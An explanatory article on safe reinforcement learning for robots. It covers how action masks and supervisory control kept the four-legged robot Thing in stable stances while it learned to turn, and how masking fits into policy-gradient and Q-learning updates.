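# Action masking and domain-knowledge constraints for safe reinforcement learning on robots

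## Why is trial-and-error learning dangerous on a robot, and where can safety be built in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program finds out which actions are bad by taking them, and on a physical robot some bad actions break things. Action masking addresses this problem with an action mask, a rule that removes some actions from the program's options in a given situation before it chooses. On a robot, the rule usually comes from something engineers already know about the machine, such as which stances make it topple. Roboticists have used the idea since at least 1997, when a four-legged robot learned to turn while such a rule kept it out of unstable stances.

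### How a robot learns from rewards

*Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, by Kober, Bagnell and Peters, describes a learning problem using a few terms. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. An *action* changes the state. After each step the learner receives a *reward*, a single number. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state; today, this is usually a neural network.

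Picture a four-legged robot standing on a flat floor and deciding which leg to lift. The state holds its joint angles, the tilt of its body and which feet touch the ground. It has four actions, one per leg. The reward might be the distance the body moves forward, with a large deduction for a fall. Lifting a leg earns nothing by itself, because the body only moves forward later, so the learner has to judge an action by everything that follows from it. The *value* of an action puts a number on this:

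$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\right]$$

In words: lift leg $a$ in stance $s$, follow the policy $\pi$ from then on, and add up the expected rewards, with each later one shrunk by a further factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. A robot that knew these values for the best possible policy would only have to lift the leg with the highest value. In practice it has to estimate them. Q-learning, a classic method, corrects the estimate after every step:

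$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the robot's new stance, $r$ is the reward it received for getting there, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Q-learning is an *off-policy* method. The maximum in the formula refers to the best next action, even if the robot takes a different one, so the robot can follow one policy while learning about another. *On-policy* methods learn only from experience that the current policy produced. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is on-policy, and *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most popular algorithm for legged robots. The distinction matters for safety because, if another component changes the robot's action, the resulting experience no longer comes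 from the policy alone, and an on-policy learner that ignores this makes biased updates.

### Why exploring means falling

Reinforcement learning requires a robot to try actions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the learner's dilemma of whether to act on what it already knows or to *explore*, which means taking actions that look worse, and may be unsafe, in order to learn more.

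The risk from exploration adds up quickly. Suppose that in every stance exactly one of the four legs is holding the robot up, so that lifting that leg tips the robot over. A learner that picks legs at random gets through ten lifts without a fall with probability $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. The danger continues even after the robot has learned which leg not to lift in each stance, because a common way to keep exploring is to pick at random a fixed share of the time. If one pick in ten is random and the rest are all correct, the robot still lifts the wrong leg once in forty lifts on average, and it has only about an 8% chance of getting through a hundred lifts without a fall.

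In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, with plain PPO and no protection. It fell about 17,458 times over 16 million time steps (the average of ten runs), or roughly once every 900 steps. With a modified PPO and a ready-made recovery policy, a separate controller that takes over near danger, the count was 830. These falls did no damage because they happened in simulation, but even 830 would be a lot on a physical robot.

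Trial-and-error learning is especially difficult on legged robots because nothing fixes the body to the ground. Ha and colleagues point out that this makes them prone to falls, and that no reliable mechanism exists for returning them to a known starting pose for the next attempt. Kober and colleagues add that repairing a robot requires money, labour and long waits.

Nearly everyone deducts reward for falling, but the penalty teaches the robot nothing until it has fallen. In the example, suppose every value starts at zero and a fall deducts 10. Until the first fall, the leg that causes a fall has the same estimated value as a harmless one. After that fall, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, its value drops to −5 and the robot starts to avoid it. A penalty of 1,000 would make the drop larger but no earlier. A learner that keeps a separate table entry for each stance also has to fall once in each stance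 to learn about it. A neural network applies what it learned to similar stances, which reduces the number of falls, but its estimate of which stances are similar can be wrong.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion about all methods that treat safety as part of the objective. The learner can still visit any state and take any action, so it can be unsafe during training, especially at the start. It usually learns a safer policy, but safety isn't guaranteed. The reward may also favor unsafe actions. Kober and colleagues give the example of a table tennis robot that may earn a high reward for hitting the ball very hard, which is likely to damage the robot.

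A robot can learn from penalties without falling. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a heavy four-legged robot learned to walk forward on real hardware over 300 episodes, and it fell in none of five trials. The algorithm adjusted the weights of reward and penalties during training. By episode 250, after about 40 minutes, the robot was moving at 0.3 metres per second. But it started with a gait that already trotted in place, with extra lift in the feet. The algorithm was therefore varying a movement that already kept the robot upright, which probably explains much of the result. Engineers supplied this domain knowledge through the starting policy.

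### Torques, joint angles, footsteps, skills

Choosing which leg to lift is already a fairly high-level action, carried out by motors turning joints. Ha and colleagues note that a learner explores in whatever action space its designer gives it, so the designer's choice determines what the random attempts look like.

At the lowest level the policy outputs torques, the turning forces at the joints. One level up it outputs a target angle for each joint, and a low-level controller (a feedback loop that turns a command into motor commands) computes the torque:

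$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the measured angle, $\dot{q}$ is its rate of change, and the engineer sets $k_p$ and $k_d$. The joint behaves as if a spring were pulling it towards the target while a damper slowed it down. At a higher level, the policy can choose footsteps and leave another controller to place the foot. At the highest level, it chooses whole skills, such as "Move forward 5 metres", an example from Kober and colleagues in which a lower-level system handles the accelerating, stopping and correcting.

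Each step up shrinks the problem. The Go1 has twelve joints, so if a designer allowed ten torque levels per joint, the robot would have $10^{12}$ possible actions at each decision, compared with four if it only chose which leg to move. The robot also makes decisions less often. According to Ha and colleagues, a torque policy makes about 1,000 decisions per second and a joint-target policy about 50, while the spring-and-damper loop underneath still runs 1,000 times per second.

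The evidence that this speeds up learning is decent but not uniform. In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, Peng and van de Panne (2016) trained simulated two-dimensional figures (a biped, a dog and a raptor) to imitate given movements. Policies that output joint-angle targets learned fastest in five of seven motions, while those that output torques were among the poorest in all seven, and the gap grew with the complexity of the body. Imitation favors joint targets, though, because the movement being copied already supplies a good default for each angle. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also covers figures that learn to move without a movement to copy. There, joint targets often sped up early learning, but their advantage was much smaller than in imitation. Joint targets may also transfer better from simulation to a real robot. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement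 Learning* (2023) supports this by arguing that the feedback loop is stable in itself once the engineer has chosen suitable values for $k_p$ and $k_d$.

For safety, predictability matters more than learning speed. Nobody can tell whether a given torque at the left knee for the next millisecond is safe, because that depends on the thousand torques that follow. An engineer can check a command like "lift the left front leg" by working out whether the other three feet will support the body's weight and testing the leg-lifting controller a few hundred times beforehand. Feedback inside the controller corrects for small disturbances, so the outcome stays close to the command. Masks are often combined with tested controllers because a rule can exclude unsafe actions only if someone can predict what those actions will do. Joint targets only partly solve the problem, since a robot can hold all its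 joints at sensible angles and still tip over. Even a controller designed to place a foot at a chosen spot will not do so reliably on ice.

Restricting a robot's actions also limits the movements it can learn. A robot that can only lift one leg at a time will never gallop, however long it trains. Kober and colleagues write from their own experience that handing part of the problem to built-in controllers "severely limits the dynamic capabilities of the robot". Ha and colleagues report that most work on learned walking still uses joint commands, mainly because they are more general. The designer must therefore weigh the best gait the robot could in principle find against the chance to check its actions beforehand.

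### How safe, and when?

"Safe" can mean several things, so claims about safe learning are hard to compare unless the meaning is specified. Brunke and colleagues write a safety requirement as a quantity $c$ that should stay at or below zero, such as the robot's tilt minus the largest tilt it can recover from.

- A **hard constraint** demands $c \le 0$ at every step, without exception.
- A **probabilistic constraint** demands that $c \le 0$ hold with at least probability $p$ at each step.
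- An **average constraint** caps the expected total cost over a whole attempt: $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k c_k\right] \le d$.

(In the last of these, $c_k$ usually counts violations, say 1 for each fall.)

These safety requirements differ more than they seem to. If a robot has a 0.999 probability of avoiding a violation at each step, and errors are independent, it will complete a 1,000-step attempt without a violation only 37% of the time. A constraint on average cost allows some violations. In some of their comparison runs, Daneshmand and colleagues charged a cost of 1 per fall and set the limit at 0.05, so a policy that fell in one attempt out of twenty would have met the requirement.

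According to Krasowski and colleagues, methods with hard safety guarantees apply only where there is a model of the robot and its surroundings that covers everything relevant to safety, including errors and disturbances. A learner that knows nothing about its own body cannot be guaranteed never to fall, because it can't tell which action would make it fall. Brunke and colleagues likewise stress that any guarantee depends on the assumptions put in. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints suit cases in which a single violation is catastrophic, while softer ones suit simulation, preferences, or violations from which the system can recover. A walking robot can face both kinds of violation, since it can recover from a stumble, but a fall down a staircase may destroy it or hurt someone standing below.

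Safety constraints also differ in when they apply. Safety during learning concerns every action the robot takes while its policy is still poor, whereas safety in use concerns only the finished policy. A policy can be safe in use without having been safe during learning, and most researchers in legged locomotion work this way. They train the policy in simulation, where falls are harmless and current software can generate nearly a million steps of experience per second, and only then move it to the robot.

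Training in simulation removes much of the need for safe exploration, but not all of it. Simulators don't capture every detail of a real robot. Ha and colleagues mention motors that behave differently as they heat up, irregular delays, and soft feet that the software treats as rigid. A policy can also come to rely on quirks of the simulator that the real world lacks. Daneshmand and colleagues describe further training on the real robot as common practice, and during that training falls again have real consequences.

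A robot that was safe during learning may still be unsafe in use, because it may meet states that its training never contained. The policy may also come to depend on a safeguard that was active throughout training. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched off the recovery policy after training, the Go1 earned less reward than with it on. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) assumes that any legged robot may fall at some time and uses a learned policy to control how it lands.

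A designer can build safety into the set of available actions, a check on the chosen action, or the learning objective. For a four-legged robot choosing which leg to lift, an action mask limits the choice to legs it can lift without tipping over. A check after the choice lets the learner pick any leg, but replaces or adjusts an unsafe pick before the motors move. Changing the objective, by penalizing falls or limiting their expected harm, keeps all four legs available but gives lower scores to policies that make the robot fall.

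## How did a four-legged robot learn to turn without being allowed an unstable stance?

*Learning to Coordinate Controllers* (Huber and Grupen, 1997) describes how Thing, a small four-legged robot with three motor-driven joints in each leg, learned to turn. It learned on its real hardware, in a single run and without a teacher. Thing chose among low-level controllers that its engineers had designed, rather than choosing motor commands itself, and an action mask removed every choice that could have left it without a stable stance.

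Other robots had already learned to walk. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, a six-legged robot used positive and negative feedback to learn when to activate each of its behaviors, so it had to make mistakes in order to learn. Huber and Grupen point out that most work of this kind ignored safety. Singh, Barto, Grupen and colleagues had done more to address it, using domain knowledge to choose the actions from which a motion-planning program could build its policy. This excluded most unacceptable policies. They conceded that the program might also miss the best solution, but argued that this was acceptable in many problems.

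### Thirteen controllers, 157 actions

Huber and Grupen built Thing's movements from three basic controllers, which they call a *control basis*. The path controller moves part of the robot to a goal while avoiding obstacles. The contact controller moves a foot to a place where it and two other feet can hold up the body. The posture controller moves the body above its planted feet until the legs are in a good position to move again. In *A control basis for multilegged walking* (1996), Huber, MacDonald and Grupen had used such controllers for gaits they designed by hand. In 1997, the robot had to learn the order of the controllers.

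Each controller works by going downhill on an error. Brock, Fagg and colleagues (2005), in *A Framework for Learning and Control in Intelligent Humanoid Robots*, write its movement as

$$\Delta e = -K\,\nabla_e \varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the error, $e$ stands for the joints that the controller moves, and $K$ sets the size of the correction. For the contact controller, the error is the net turning effect on the body about its centre of mass. For the posture controller, it measures how badly the legs are placed for producing motion and force.

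A basic controller works only once it is bound to particular legs. In *A Framework for the Development of Robot Behavior*, Grupen and Huber list 13 bound controllers for turning, which doesn't need the path controller. Twelve are contact controllers, because there are four ways to choose three of the four feet, and for each choice the controller can move any one of the three legs. The other is a posture controller that uses all four legs to rotate the body while the feet stay in place.

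Two controllers can also run at once under a rule that Huber and Grupen call "subject to". One is dominant, and the subordinate one may only make movements that don't disturb it. For a single dominant error with gradient $g$, the rule amounts to

$$a = a_{\text{dom}} + \left(I - \frac{g\,g^{\top}}{g^{\top}g}\right)a_{\text{sub}}$$

The bracket removes the part of the subordinate movement that would change the dominant error. Suppose that this error changes only when the body moves forwards or backwards, and that the subordinate controller asks for 3 cm forwards and 4 cm to the left. The rule deletes the 3 cm and lets the 4 cm through. (Grupen and Huber give a slightly looser version, in which the subordinate movement may also reduce the dominant error.)

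Thing had 157 composite actions. These could consist of 13 controllers running alone, 132 ordered pairs of different contact controllers, and 12 pairs in which the posture controller runs subject to a contact controller.

### From continuous motion to 16 states

Thing has 12 joints, and each can stand at any angle in its range, so a table can't have an entry for every position. Huber and Grupen instead let each action run until it *converges*, meaning that its error has stopped changing, before the learner chooses another. Because the controllers correct small disturbances, runs that start from slightly different positions should end in much the same condition. The learner can therefore use only the conditions that hold at the end and ignore the joint positions in between.

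Five true-or-false *predicates* describe the robot's state. Predicates $p_1$ to $p_4$ indicate whether each of the four three-legged stances is stable, and $p_5$ indicates whether the posture controller has converged. The three contact controllers for a given stance share a predicate because they have the same target condition. This gives $2^5 = 32$ combinations, compared with $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ if each of the thirteen controllers had its own predicate.

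It takes only a little geometry to decide whether a stance is stable, because Thing walks quasi-statically: it moves slowly enough that it would stay upright if it stopped at any moment. Let $c$ be the point on the floor directly below the centre of mass and let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be the positions of three feet. Then there are three numbers such that

$$c = \lambda_1 f_1 + \lambda_2 f_2 + \lambda_3 f_3, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 = 1$$

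and each $\lambda_i$ is the share of the robot's weight that foot $i$ carries. If all three are positive, $c$ lies inside the triangle between the feet and the robot can stand on them. A negative share would mean that the floor had to pull that foot down. Floors can't do that, so the robot tips over.

Huber and Grupen then cut down the 32 combinations with two rules. One is the safety rule. At least one three-legged stance must be stable at all times:

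$$p_1 \lor p_2 \lor p_3 \lor p_4$$

This removes only the two combinations in which all four are false, one for each value of $p_5$, and leaves 30.

The other rule describes the robot's kinematics, the positions its body and legs can take. If the four feet are the corners of a rectangle, the diagonal from the right front foot to the left rear foot splits it into two triangles. Each triangle is a three-footed stance, one without the left front foot and the other without the right rear foot. The centre of mass can't be above both triangles, so these two stances can't both be stable. The same is true of the two stances on either side of the other diagonal. Each pair therefore has three possibilities (one stable, the other stable, or neither), which gives $3 \times 3 = 9$ combinations. The safety rule has already excluded the one with no stable stance, so eight remain.

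| Rules applied | Patterns of stable stances | Combinations with $p_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 32 |
| At least one stance is stable | 15 | 30 |
| Opposing stances are not both stable | 8 | 16 |

Huber and Grupen's diagram of the resulting system also has 16 states. One stance is stable in eight of them, and two neighbouring stances are stable in the other eight.

Most of the reduction comes from the kinematic rule, which is unrelated to safety. It deletes 14 combinations that the robot could never be in, so the learner loses nothing. The safety rule deletes two combinations that the robot could reach, so enforcing it means forbidding actions. The kinematic rule would fail if Thing could put one foot inside the triangle formed by the other three, though its legs presumably don't reach that far. If they did, two opposing stances could be stable together, and the robot would then be in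 a state missing from its model. It wouldn't necessarily fall over, but the supervisor would have no correct entry for that state.

### A supervisor that can only forbid

The safety rule is about states, but a learner chooses actions. To turn the rule into limits on actions, Huber and Grupen used the theory of *discrete event systems*, which Ramadge and Wonham had been developing since 1982. Such a system changes through separate events, such as a machine breaking down or a data packet arriving. Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, divides events into uncontrollable ones and controllable ones, which can be prevented. A *supervisor* follows the events so far and determines which ones may come next, but only by disabling controllable events. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that the term "supervisor"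 was meant to distinguish this "disabling agent" from an ordinary controller, which forces things to happen.

A designer can't simply write down any set of permitted behavior and expect a supervisor to enforce it. Let $L$ contain all sequences of events that are physically possible, let $K$ contain the permitted ones together with all their beginnings, and let $\Sigma_u$ be the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can hold the system to $K$ only if

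$$K\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq K$$

If an uncontrollable event could follow a permitted sequence, the sequence with that event added must also be permitted. Otherwise, the designer has to shrink $K$ until this condition holds. Ramadge and Wonham show that there is always a unique largest subset of $K$ that satisfies it, although that subset may be empty.

They illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each doorway is for either the cat or the mouse, and the supervisor can close every doorway except the cat's doorway between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to get back to where they started. The supervisor also has to prevent the state with the cat in room 1 and the mouse in room 3, because it can't stop the cat from walking through to the mouse. The finished supervisor keeps each animal shut in its starting room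 while the other is out.

The goal is to find the largest set because, as Wonham and colleagues note, disabling everything is usually a valid but useless solution. For example, Thing would satisfy its safety rule if it never lifted a foot.

On Thing, starting a controller is a controllable event, but the outcome of its run is uncontrollable. Brock and colleagues describe the supervisor's task as restricting controllable events so that no uncontrollable event can break a constraint. The supervisor must therefore remove any action that has a modelled outcome outside the permitted states, even when the likely outcome is fine.

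The geometry shows roughly how much this takes away. Suppose that only the stance without the left front foot is stable. Three contact controllers move the left front foot, one for each stance that includes it, and the robot can run any of them while it stands on the other three feet. The remaining nine would lift a foot that is holding it up. So the mask leaves three of the 12 contact controllers. In a state with two stable stances, either of two legs can move, though not both at once, and six of the 12 remain. (These counts are for contact controllers running alone. The supervisor had to screen the combinations too.)

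The theory was not well received at first. One anonymous reviewer said that finite automata, the state diagrams on which it rests, "have no place in control engineering". The hostility reflected a real difficulty, since the number of states multiplies with every component. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have about 10 million states. Thing avoids this problem only because five predicates describe everything its supervisor needs.

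### Learning in fifteen minutes

Huber and Grupen ran Q-learning on top of the supervisor, so the robot chose only among the actions the supervisor permitted. The reward was 1 when a step turned the body in the desired direction, −1 when it turned the body the other way, and 0 when the heading stayed the same. There was no penalty for falling, because the supervisor was designed to prevent falls.

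The posture controller can turn the body only as far as the planted legs allow. To turn further, the robot has to move its feet. These foot movements bring no reward themselves, but Q-learning gradually assigns them value because they make later turns possible, and a gait emerges as a cycle of foot movements and body rotations.

Thing picked all its actions at random at first, and the share of random picks fell to 10% over the run. The random picks came only from the permitted list, so Thing could safely try every action on it from the start. The experiment was one continuous run, so nobody had to work out how to return a fallen robot to its starting pose.

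Thing learned a turning gait in about 500 decision steps, or some 15 minutes, and Huber and Grupen report no unsafe situation during that time. The robot made a decision just under every two seconds on average. In the same 15 minutes, a typical joint-target policy would make about 45,000 decisions, and a torque policy about 900,000.

Five hundred steps is also too few to explore the problem fully. The table has 2,512 entries (16 states times 157 actions), so Thing can't have tried each one even once. The supervisor had ruled out many of these, and a robot that settles into a cycle visits only some of the states. The result is therefore good evidence that Thing's gait works, but weak evidence that it is the best one.

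### What the safety claim depends on

Fifteen minutes without a fall is weak evidence of safety. If the steps were independent, 500 steps without a failure would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 0.6% per step, or about one fall every five minutes at Thing's pace. The case for the mask therefore has to rest on the argument that unsafe stances are unreachable, and the strength of that argument depends on the accuracy of the model it uses.

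The model assumes a flat floor that does not move, where the positions of the feet and the centre of mass determine whether a stance is stable. On loose gravel or ice, a foot can slide after the controller has placed it, making a stable stance unstable. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, a slip is an uncontrollable event. A supervisor can guard against such an event only if its designer included it in the model, as with the cat's door. The same is true of a load that shifts the centre of mass or a push from a person.

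Detecting convergence is another weak point. Brock and colleagues note that a controller's error can stop changing either because the controller has reached its goal or because something has halted its progress, such as the limit of a leg's reach or a failed component. The rate of change alone can't distinguish the two. If the robot recorded "stable" whenever the error stopped changing, a leg stuck halfway would count as a good foothold, and the mask would then allow another leg to lift. Grupen and Huber therefore define convergence for the contact controllers so that it counts only when the stance is in fact stable. That is the right condition, but the robot must then know where its feet and its centre of mass are, and the safety of the next step depends on those estimates.

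The stability rule also limits speed. Quasi-static walking lets the designer ignore momentum, but most fast gaits rely on it. A trotting robot swings two diagonally opposite legs at a time and stands on the other two. No three-legged stance is available during the swing, so $p_1$ to $p_4$ are all false and the supervisor forbids the movement, even if the robot could do it safely. Ramadge and Wonham's theory gives the least restrictive supervisor for a given safety rule, but it doesn't test whether the rule itself is stricter than necessary. This matters little for a slow turn on a laboratory floor, but a robot that had to run would need a different rule, and probably a much harder calculation to check it.

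Huber and Grupen also did not report a run with the supervisor switched off, which is understandable with a single robot that could break. Nobody therefore knows how many falls the mask prevented, but the geometry suggests there were many. If Thing had picked freely among the 12 contact controllers, between half and three quarters of its picks would have lifted a supporting foot. Even at the lower rate, it would have made ten picks without tipping over only about once in a thousand tries.

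It is harder to say how much the mask sped up learning, because Thing also had ready-made controllers and a state space of only 16 entries. Those two features would probably have made learning fast even without the mask, as long as the robot stayed on its feet. A comparison in simulation could have separated these effects.

### From turning to walking, and to hands

Huber and Grupen then built larger skills out of learned ones. *A Hybrid Architecture for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2000) covers learning on several levels, where a whole learned skill can serve as a single action. Grupen and Huber later presented Thing's training as a form of development, modelled on how infants acquire movements in stages. In this scheme, the supervisor not only rules out unsafe actions but also limits which controllers the robot may try at a given stage, so Thing learns to rotate with 13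 controllers before it gets a larger set.

Once the robot has learned to rotate, it can use that gait as a single action in the next task. Brock and colleagues report that Thing learned to navigate significantly better when it could use ready-made gaits for turning and for walking in a line. The legs may move in a different order each time a gait is used, for instance to avoid an obstacle. The safety argument still holds as long as the supervisor keeps checking the individual steps, because a policy that only chooses a sequence of gaits cannot request a forbidden stance.

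The same laboratory also applied the control basis to robot hands. The researchers defined four grasp controllers for a three-fingered hand, one for each combination of two or three fingers, and ran each controller 35 times on each of three shapes (cylinders, cubes and triangular prisms). From these 420 grasps they built 61 models of how the error changes as a grasp develops. The models let the learner tell situations apart while a controller was still running, which Thing's learner could not do with its five predicates. In simulated tests, the hand's learner needed a median of four touches to reach a good grasp. A comparison program that knew the type of object in advance and used only the best single controller needed about 20 touches for cylinders and 30 for the other shapes.

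These are strong results for learning over ready-made controllers, but they add little on safety because Brock and colleagues measured grasp quality and the number of touches, and did not compare how often the hand dropped or damaged something with and without a safety rule.

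## How is an unsafe action removed from a finite list of choices?

Thing's learner chose actions from a table, so its supervisor only had to rule out some entries. Most learners today use a neural network that gives every action a probability, so the mask has to change those probabilities.

Suppose a four-legged robot can lift leg 1, 2, 3 or 4, or wait. Its policy gives the highest probability, 0.40, to lifting leg 1, but that leg is holding the robot up. The program therefore sets that probability to zero. The other four probabilities add up to 0.60, so the program renormalises them by dividing each by 0.60, which brings the total back to 1.

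| Action | Before masking | After masking leg 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift leg 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Lift leg 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Lift leg 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Lift leg 4 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Wait | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The preferences among the permitted actions don't change: leg 2 is still one and a half times as likely as leg 3. In symbols, let $m(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is in the safe action set for state $s$, and 0 if it isn't. Krasowski and colleagues define the masked policy in an equivalent way to

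$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

### Masking the scores

In practice, programs usually apply the mask one step earlier. A policy network first produces a score $z_i$ for each action, which can be any number, and a function called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program replaces the score of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as $-10^8$. A computer stores $e^{-10^8}$ as zero, so the forbidden action contributes nothing to the softmax sum, and the softmax renormalises the probabilities of the remaining actions. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) expresses this operation as adding $\log m$ to each score, where $\log m$ is zero for a permitted action and a very large negative number for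 a forbidden one.

The whole procedure for one decision is:

1. Work out $m(s,a)$ for every action on the list, for instance with a stability calculation like Thing's.
2. Run the policy network to get the scores.
3. Replace the score of every action with $m(s,a) = 0$ by the large negative number.
4. Apply the softmax and draw an action from the result.
5. Store the mask together with the state, the action and the reward, because the learning update needs it again.

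If the mask forbids all five actions, their scores are all equal, so the softmax gives each one a probability of 0.2. The robot then picks an unsafe action at random, with no error message. To prevent this, the designer needs an action that is always permitted or a fallback outside the policy. "Wait" can be the always-permitted action for a robot that walks quasi-statically, but not for one in the middle of a jump.

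Masking an unsafe action leaves the list at its full length. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, mask steering angles instead of shortening the list each time, because the entries in a shortened list could change meaning. The first entry might mean "steer left" at one moment and "steer right" at the next, so the learner could not work out what it does.

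### Why the gradient remains valid

PPO and related methods learn by changing the scores directly. If the robot takes action $a$ and then collects a total reward $G$, the basic version of the update moves each score in proportion to

$$G\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i = a] - \pi_m(a_i \mid s)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=a]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. Say the robot lifts leg 2 and $G$ is 1. The score of leg 2 goes up by 0.50 units, the scores of leg 3, leg 4 and waiting go down by 0.33, 0.12 and 0.05, and the score of leg 1 doesn't move.

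This update is valid even though the mask comes from outside the network. Programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2 had used masks for years with only a few sentences of explanation before *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) showed why the update is valid. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are differentiable functions of the network's parameters. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies these methods, requires this differentiability and therefore applies to the masked policy.

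The proof shows that the update points in the right direction on average for the policy the robot is following. On-policy learning therefore causes no difficulty, because the robot carries out exactly the action its masked policy drew. The proof doesn't show that masking speeds up learning or that the mask is correct. If the mask leaves only one action, that action has probability 1, the scores don't change, and the robot learns nothing about choosing in that state.

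A program loses this property if it draws the action from the masked probabilities but computes the update from the original ones. In the example, the score of leg 1 would then fall by 0.40, although the robot never lifted leg 1. The mismatch causes a further problem in PPO, which compares the new probability of an action with the old one and typically stops rewarding changes of more than 20%. If the program stored 0.50 for leg 2 with the mask on and recomputed 0.30 with it off, the comparison would show a 40% drop even though the network hadn't changed.

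Huang and Ontañón tested a learner that used the mask to draw actions but not to update its policy. Its policy changed far more from one update to the next than any other they trained. On their largest problem, it needed 49% of the training budget to reach the target score, while the correct version, which used the mask for both, needed 18%. On their smallest problem it ended with a higher score than the correct version, so the mistake is easy to miss.

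### The mask in Q-learning

A Q-learner has no probabilities to renormalise, so the program restricts both its highest-value picks and its random picks to the safe action set. The mask also has to apply in a third place, the maximum over the next state's actions in the learning target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s', a')$$

Here $A_{\text{safe}}(s')$ is the set of safe actions in the next state. Krasowski and colleagues restrict the maximum to this set, as does *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The restriction is easy to forget because the robot never carries out the action that attains the maximum.

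Suppose a step earns a reward of 1, the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the best safe action in the next stance is worth 4. Suppose also that the network wrongly assigns a value of 9 to an unsafe action in that stance that the robot has never tried. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$ with the mask and $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$ without it.

An ordinary Q-learner would eventually try the overvalued action, fall, and correct the estimate, but a masked learner never tries it, so the 9 can stay in place indefinitely and inflate the value of every step that leads to that state. The robot would learn to move into stances where a forbidden action has a high estimated value, and then be unable to take it. A table that starts at zero has the same problem whenever the true values are negative, because a forbidden action keeps its initial zero and so appears to be the best option.

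### Does masking speed up learning?

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in a small strategy game in which a worker harvests resources and carries them back to its base. At each step the learner picks a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares hold a unit the learner can command, so larger maps have many more invalid choices. Some learners had a mask over the choice of units. Others could pick any square but received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for an invalid choice. Each result is the average of four runs of 500,000 steps.

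| Map | Chance that a random square is valid | Best score with a penalty | Score with a mask | Score after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 2.0% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 eventually worked as well as the mask, but it took 14% of the training budget to reach the target score, compared with 9% for the mask. With the largest penalty, the learner on that map stopped making invalid choices but also never harvested anything. On every larger map, the learners trained with penalties earned almost no reward. The masked learner's time to the target score only doubled, from 9% to 18% of the budget, as the number of squares grew 36-fold.

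These results concern efficiency, because an invalid choice in this game wastes a turn but does no damage. They also suggest the gain depends on how much of the list the mask removes. A robot choosing among five actions, four of them safe, is closer to the 4×4 map than to the 24×24 map. Thing, with 157 composite actions, most of them forbidden in any given stance, probably falls between the two maps.

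Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation of why unmasked learners do so badly. Suppose that lifting leg 1 is wrong in every stance the robot has met so far, but is the only way forward in a stance it hasn't reached yet. Each update lowers the score of leg 1 in the familiar stances. The network uses the same parameters for all stances, so the score also drops in the new one, where lifting leg 1 would be right. If a policy starts with equal probabilities for $n$ actions, the probability of the needed action on first arrival is at most

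$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $K$ adds up the push from all the updates so far. With five actions and $K = 3$, the probability has fallen from 20% to 1% or less before the robot has had a single chance to use the action. The proof assumes that the network's internal description of a state stays fixed during training, which isn't true of real networks, but the effect appeared in experiments anyway. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending a staircase while standing on one fell from about 2% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. With a mask it stayed at roughly 50% or higher.

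The gain in learning speed was more modest. With the most elaborate of three network designs, the masked learner reached a return of 1.0 after 63% of its training frames and the unmasked learner after 84%. Each figure had a spread of 11 to 12 percentage points across four runs. In a simpler version of Craftax, the two finished about equal.

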